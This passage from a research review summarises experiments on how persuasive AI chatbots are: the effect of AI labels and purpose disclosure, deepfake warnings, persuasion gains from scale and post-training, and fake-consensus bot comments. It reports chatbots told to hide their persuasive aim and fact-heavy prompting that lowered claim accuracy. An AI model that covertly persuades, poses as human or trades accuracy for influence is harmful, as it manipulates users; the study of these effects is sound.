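However, the researchers removed 87 people, nearly a third of the human-label group, because they doubted that their partner was human. About 180 remained. Removing the doubters makes some sense, since they didn't hold the belief the researchers were testing. But it leaves a more trusting group, who might have been easier for anyone to persuade. If the 87 had responded like the people with the AI label, including them would reduce the human label's advantage to about 4 points. If their views hadn't changed at all, it would fall below 2 points.

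Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues because health is a more personal topic than most conspiracy theories, and because people may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. Both explanations are plausible, and repeating the experiment with other topics could test them. For now, the human label's advantage in Ballot and colleagues' study is the best evidence that passing as human can make AI more persuasive.

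### Disclosing the purpose

Labels can also fail because people already know they are dealing with AI. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. An equivalence test showed that any effect of the label was smaller than 3.7 points in either direction.

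But 98–99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, with or without the label. Nearly 30% of those who hadn't seen a label remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore shows that this label had very little effect on people using an obvious chatbot, but not how it would affect people who would otherwise believe they were talking to a person.

A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions to argue for a particular position and hide its aim. People were more resistant when they knew the chatbot's purpose, and the shift was only 6.3 points, about half as large.

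Other beliefs about the AI can also affect how persuasive it is. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had received a strong warning about a model's political bias rated it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive. But in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, explicit warnings about flattery lowered trust in a flattering AI without reducing its influence. A plain AI label didn't lower trust.

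### Fake videos with a warning

An argument for a policy can be just as good no matter who wrote it. But a fake video of a confession is no evidence of guilt, so viewers who know it is fake should ignore it completely.

Many people are still influenced by a deepfake video even when warned that it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a face-swapped video of a fictional official admitting to a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The table shows the average ratings in the second experiment, including those for a version in which noise covered the confession.

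| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|---|
| Confession covered by noise | None | −0.29 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 |
| Deepfake | "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 |
| Deepfake | "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect. Across the three experiments, 45–54% of people who saw a warning and accepted that the video was fake still used it to judge the person guilty.

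The scenario may have exaggerated this effect. The official was fictional and participants knew almost nothing else about him, so some may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Their results also give some direct evidence on the liar's dividend. When they put the specific warning on a genuine video of the confession, the share of people who found the official guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. The general warning also made people doubt the genuine video, so the researchers recommend against using that warning.

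Realism may do little to make some false claims more persuasive. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals on 443 people. The videos planted false memories and in some cases reduced voting intention by up to 20%, but they weren't consistently more effective than plain text.

### Do better models persuade more?

The largest study of this question is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Researchers measured how much more these adults agreed with the model's side than people who hadn't had the conversation did.

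Persuasion rose by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model (interval 1.1 to 2.1). The rise was 1.8 points among openly available models that the researchers had trained to converse in the same way. Among commercial models, which companies had refined by their own methods, the estimated rise was 0.3 points, and the true figure could be zero.

Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds, made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although both were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that getting the same gain from scale would take more than 100 times the computing power. They also improved a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by training a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the small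 model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. Instructions to use facts and evidence raised the average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But with these instructions, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself didn't seem to help, because telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

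The effects partly lasted. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained.

### Results from newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. In August 2025, chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should get cheaper college tuition raised support for the policy by 20 percentage points, while a human campaign video raised it by 13.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models are now more persuasive than campaign adverts. But the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven turns, so the format may explain part of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI were 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

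Chen and colleagues tested newer models in November and found generally smaller effects. But in August everyone heard the same side of an issue, while in November the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view, so the smaller effects don't show that the newer models were worse at persuading.

Grok 4 was tested in both rounds, so its results allow a rough comparison between them. On the minimum wage, its effect was 12.7 points in August and 10.7 in November. The table shows how much larger the effects of the other companies' models were.

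| Company | Lead over Grok 4, August 2025 | Lead over Grok 4, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.2 points (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.0 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | −1.0 points (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 points (GPT-5) |
| Google | 1.4 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2.9 points (Gemini 3) |

All three leads grew, which suggests that the newer models were more persuasive. But each change has a margin of error of up to about five points, and one shared model is not enough to fully correct for the change in design.

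The same prompt can affect models differently, which also makes these comparisons difficult. Chen and colleagues reused the fact-based instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. These instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. Across all the conversations, persuasion was almost unrelated to citing sources and numbers but strongly related to urging people to act, for example by signing a petition. Factual claims may therefore matter less for newer models than the earlier study suggested, although these correlations don't prove causation.

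Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured a 12.6-point shift with GPT-5.6. That isn't much larger than the 11.8 points for GPT-4o from March 2025, even though they deliberately chose issues on which people had been easy to persuade. Their conversations were shorter and they measured the change differently, so this doesn't show that progress has stopped, but it gives some reason to doubt that AI's ability to persuade has improved as fast as its other abilities.

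### Why a score near 50% says little about persuasion

Readers found text from larger versions of GPT-3 harder to recognise, until their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models are also more persuasive, but their persuasiveness can keep rising after it matches that of human writers, because a model can produce better arguments than most people. Any limit depends on how far people are willing to change their minds.

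As with scams, better imitation adds little once most people can't recognise AI. Suppose a new model raises the share of people who mistake it for a human from 50% to 70%. If that belief increases persuasion by 5.9 points, as in the Covid experiment, the average effect rises by 1.2 points. Using the 1.0-point difference from the policy messages, it rises by 0.2 points. Both increases are well below the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o.

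Passing as human and persuading people can conflict. GPT-4.5 passed as human with the help of a persona prompt to be introverted and use slang. With the fact-based prompt, GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims in a conversation, which few people could do while typing. A company that wanted the most persuasive chatbot might therefore build one that is easy to recognise as AI, which would count as a step backwards on a discrimination test.

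### Where seeming human could still matter

Nearly all of these experiments measured the effect of one message or one short conversation. Believing that the other party is human may matter more when trust builds over weeks. The WhatsApp experiment by Gressel and colleagues lasted a week, but all the volunteers thought both partners were human, so it can't show how many would have trusted the AI agent if they had known it was an AI.

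There is some evidence that believing AI wrote something can reduce people's initial trust in it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Many websites now contain a similar mixture of human and AI writing.

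Fake popular support depends much more directly on deception. A thousand supportive comments suggest that a thousand people agree, but only if readers think people wrote them. Gallegos and colleagues raise this danger, but their experiment couldn't measure it because it used single messages.

Suppose a comment thread has ten real people who support a policy, ten who oppose it, and 30 AI supporters (these counts are invented). Support would appear to be 80%. If readers tried to ignore the AI comments but caught only half of them, and also discarded 40% of the real ones, they would still see 78% support. A detector that caught 97% of the AI comments, with no false alarms, would bring the figure down to 52%. Readers could therefore badly misjudge public opinion, but this calculation doesn't show how much that would change their own views.

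People may also refuse to talk to an AI. If a label left persuasion unchanged but halved the number of people who started a conversation, it would halve the total effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their experiment couldn't detect this, because participants had to complete two rounds of chat. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had used chatbots before, which probably left out many who would refuse.

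Evidence on who stays in a conversation is limited, and not all of it suggests that people are more likely to stay when their partner is presented as human. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants averaged seven turns when they needed only two, but they had already agreed to take part in a paid study. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, 47.5% of people dropped out when told their partner was an "expert", compared with 42.7% when told it was an AI.
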